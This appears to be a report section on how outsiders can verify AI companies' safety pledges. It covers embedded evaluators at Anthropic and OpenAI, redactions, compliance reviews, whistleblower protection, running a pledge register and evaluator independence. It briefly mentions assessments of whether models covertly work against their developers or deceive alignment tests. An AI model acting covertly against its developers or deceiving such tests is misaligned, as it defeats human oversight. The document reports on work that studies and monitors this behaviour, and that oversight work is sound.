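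In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of evaluators continuing, "employee-like access". The pledge, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), includes checking whether a company follows its safety "practices and commitments". On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also made a similar pledge in September, and on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

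EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes Anthropic's terms. Apollo's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
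| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Approved staff for six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI, and selected tests |
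| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | One report, without results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what falls into them | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information; a board committee gets the full version |

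METR's work at OpenAI will focus on misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training that rewards a model for good results). METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and for checking pledges he seems right.

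OpenAI's protocols also include disclosure periods, during which it can ask assessors to delay publication. METR published its first findings under the new arrangement at Anthropic three weeks after the announcement.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders could never settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, but access to a private version of the report and other internal data let METR at least contradict the company on it.

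According to METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

The chair of a British parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that the company couldn't give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A register that relied on such a report should therefore list the pledge as "kept, according to METR" rather than "kept".

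The right to describe what is missing may be the most useful term in these agreements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the deal. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and will describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Readers can then tell a company with no problems from one that evaluators weren't allowed to examine properly.

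OpenAI's arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

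The register would need separate entries for the White House accord and Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord, which asks for an outside auditor or evaluator, but not the pledge. The pledge's entry should stay open for now because OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase.

Companies can also refuse an evaluator altogether. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model for testing by a leading British safety institute.

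### Reviews that go through the promises one by one

The four assessments announced at OpenAI all concern how models behave and whether the company would notice, so its promise to restrict access to model weights, for instance, would remain "not checkable". None of the assessments works through the company's pledges in order.

A third-party compliance review would fill that gap. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an independent reviewer assess whether a company follows its own framework. The paper sets out options, from minimal to comprehensive, for who does the review, what they read, how often they do it and how much they publish. It also acknowledges the cost, the risk of leaks and the possible damage to a company's reputation.

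The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Listing these levels in a register would help readers distinguish a week of interviews from a year of full access, which would otherwise both appear as "audited".

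The Midas Project welcomes AVERI's work but warns that audits mean little if the standards lack substance, as it believes they do in Anthropic's legally required framework. The reviewer should therefore work from the register, which also includes the voluntary promises, and give a verdict on every entry marked "open" or "not checkable". If the company refused to show the evidence for an entry, the reviewer would record the refusal.

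METR has already tried a suitable format. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company and then one public report. The assessment covers companies rather than individual models, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically, so it doesn't depend on a product launch. It is weaker for this purpose because the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

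Reviewers also need common methods. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, EconoTimes reported. She added that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it, and that software may let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

### Employees who report a breach

Evaluators mostly see what a company shows them, but employees may know what it left out. For instance, the emails about OpenAI's rushed security checks became public through a leak.

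California's SB 53 protects some of these people. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and bars AI developers from punishing them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. The protections don't cover giving documents to a journalist or a tracker, and they leave out many employees in other jobs.

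Embedded evaluators are a poor substitute for such channels. Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that. This protects the company against rumours, but an employee who contradicts the company needs documents.

A register shouldn't encourage people to break confidentiality agreements when they may not understand the consequences. It should direct them to lawyers and legal channels, and use their evidence once a regulator, a court or a careful journalist has made it public. If documents arrive anyway, the maintainers need a secure way to receive them, legal advice, and a second source before they change any pledge's status.

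### Surviving the people who run it

A safety pledge may outlast the grant, enthusiasm or career of whoever tracks it. AI Lab Watch depends on one person, while the older collection of AI companies' terms that began at Sciences Po survived because volunteers took it over. Whoever runs the register should choose a successor at the start. A simple agreement could give a named university or library control of the website and accounts if nobody updated the register for 90 days.

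The register also needs several hosts. It could build on Open Terms Archive's generative-AI collection but should keep full copies with at least two other organisations, preferably in different countries. An open licence would let anyone copy the register, so it should avoid material it can't share, such as the licensed data that kept Kaspereit from publishing SBTi's history.

Companies shouldn't pay for the register. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Evaluators can therefore raise a lot of money without charging the companies, at least if they are well known and the public is worried about AI, but it would be harder to raise money for a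 little-known register.

Donors can have interests too, including shares in AI companies. The register should name its donors, limit how much any one of them gives, and keep enough in reserve to run for a year if the largest donor leaves. Public money would make it less dependent on them, and Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding. But governments also make agreements with AI companies that they prefer to keep private, so they shouldn't be the only funders either.

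Mistakes are certain over so many years, and the register's maintainers should correct them in public. METR (2026) did this well in May when it updated an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report. It published both versions, with an appendix on the differences, and promised another update if Anthropic's final changes affected its opinion. Anyone who found an error in the register could report it, and the corrected entry would show the old text, the new text and the date. A company's reply would stay attached to the entry even if the maintainers rejected it.

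### Where AI can do the reading

AI tools could do most of the routine reading. They can compare two versions of a framework, find the passages about a particular pledge, and draft an entry. But a person should read the documents behind each draft, because a wrong entry could accuse a company of something it didn't do.

The tool should quote the exact sentence behind each finding so that ordinary software can easily confirm that the sentence appears in the saved capture. This check catches invented quotations but not real quotations that the tool has misread, so a person should still approve every change of status.

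Missed changes are harder to catch than false alarms. Suppose companies make 1,000 edits in a year and 40 of them weaken a pledge. A tool that detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 84 edits, 36 of them correctly. People would then read 84 edits instead of 1,000. But four of the edits that weaken a pledge would be among the 916 that nobody read, and a random check of 100 of those would have only a 37% chance of finding at least one.

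A better test is to mix in old edits already known to be important, such as Anthropic's dropped promise to pause, and count how many the tool misses. The maintainers should repeat the test whenever they change models.

### Cost, secrets, gaming and capture

A basic register would be fairly cheap. The 2023 White House commitments need 128 entries (eight for each of 16 companies), the eight numbered Seoul commitments need another 128, and the five dated items in the 2026 accord need 30. If each of the 286 entries took two hours of work twice a year, the register would take 1,144 hours a year, less than one full-time job. Companies' own frameworks would add many more entries, and legal advice would cost extra. Reviews inside companies are far more expensive because they need specialists for months.

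Security is a stronger objection to inside reviews than to the register, which needs no secrets. Evaluators are attractive targets for hackers. METR disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on the company's own premises and equipment, as METR does at Anthropic and the assessors will at OpenAI. For many pledges, they could also publish a verdict without the evidence, for example by confirming that a company restricts access to its weights without revealing how.

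Companies could also game the register by making dozens of trivial promises and keeping them all. The maintainers can make this less rewarding by not publishing a total or percentage for each company. They could also record separately how demanding each promise is, as SaferAI does for whole frameworks, though neither step will stop companies from promising less.

The hardest problem is keeping evaluators independent of the companies they assess. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, too many social ties to the people it assesses, and access that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work from the same shared research centre as METR. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

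An evaluator that needs a company's permission to return has a reason to be gentle. METR's November reports count somewhat against this concern, since METR disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold and told readers how much evidence the company had removed. Using several evaluators, rotating them and publishing their conflicts of interest would help, but the company could still revoke access. Probably only a law that guaranteed access would remove the incentive to be gentle.

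### Which parts would add the most

This ranking compares each part with what outsiders can already do:

| Rank | Part | What it would add | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compliance reviews with inside access | Regular evidence on internal practices and conditional promises | Companies can refuse, restrict or redact |
| 2 | The register | A lasting record of every promise, including those that companies dropped | Steady funding for dull work |
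| 3 | Protected whistleblowers | Evidence that a company hid from its evaluators | Narrow legal protection; nobody can plan for it |
| 4 | Standard company reports | Definite claims to test, and much less searching | Companies describe themselves |
| 5 | Several hosts and a successor | Little in the first year, but possibly the whole record in the tenth | Easy to postpone |
| 6 | AI reading tools | Lower costs and faster detection of changes | Missed changes and misreadings |

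Inside reviews matter most because outsiders can't check the most important promises, such as securing model weights and not releasing a model that is too dangerous. But the register should be built first, because it needs nobody's permission and would give the first reviewers a list of what to ask for.
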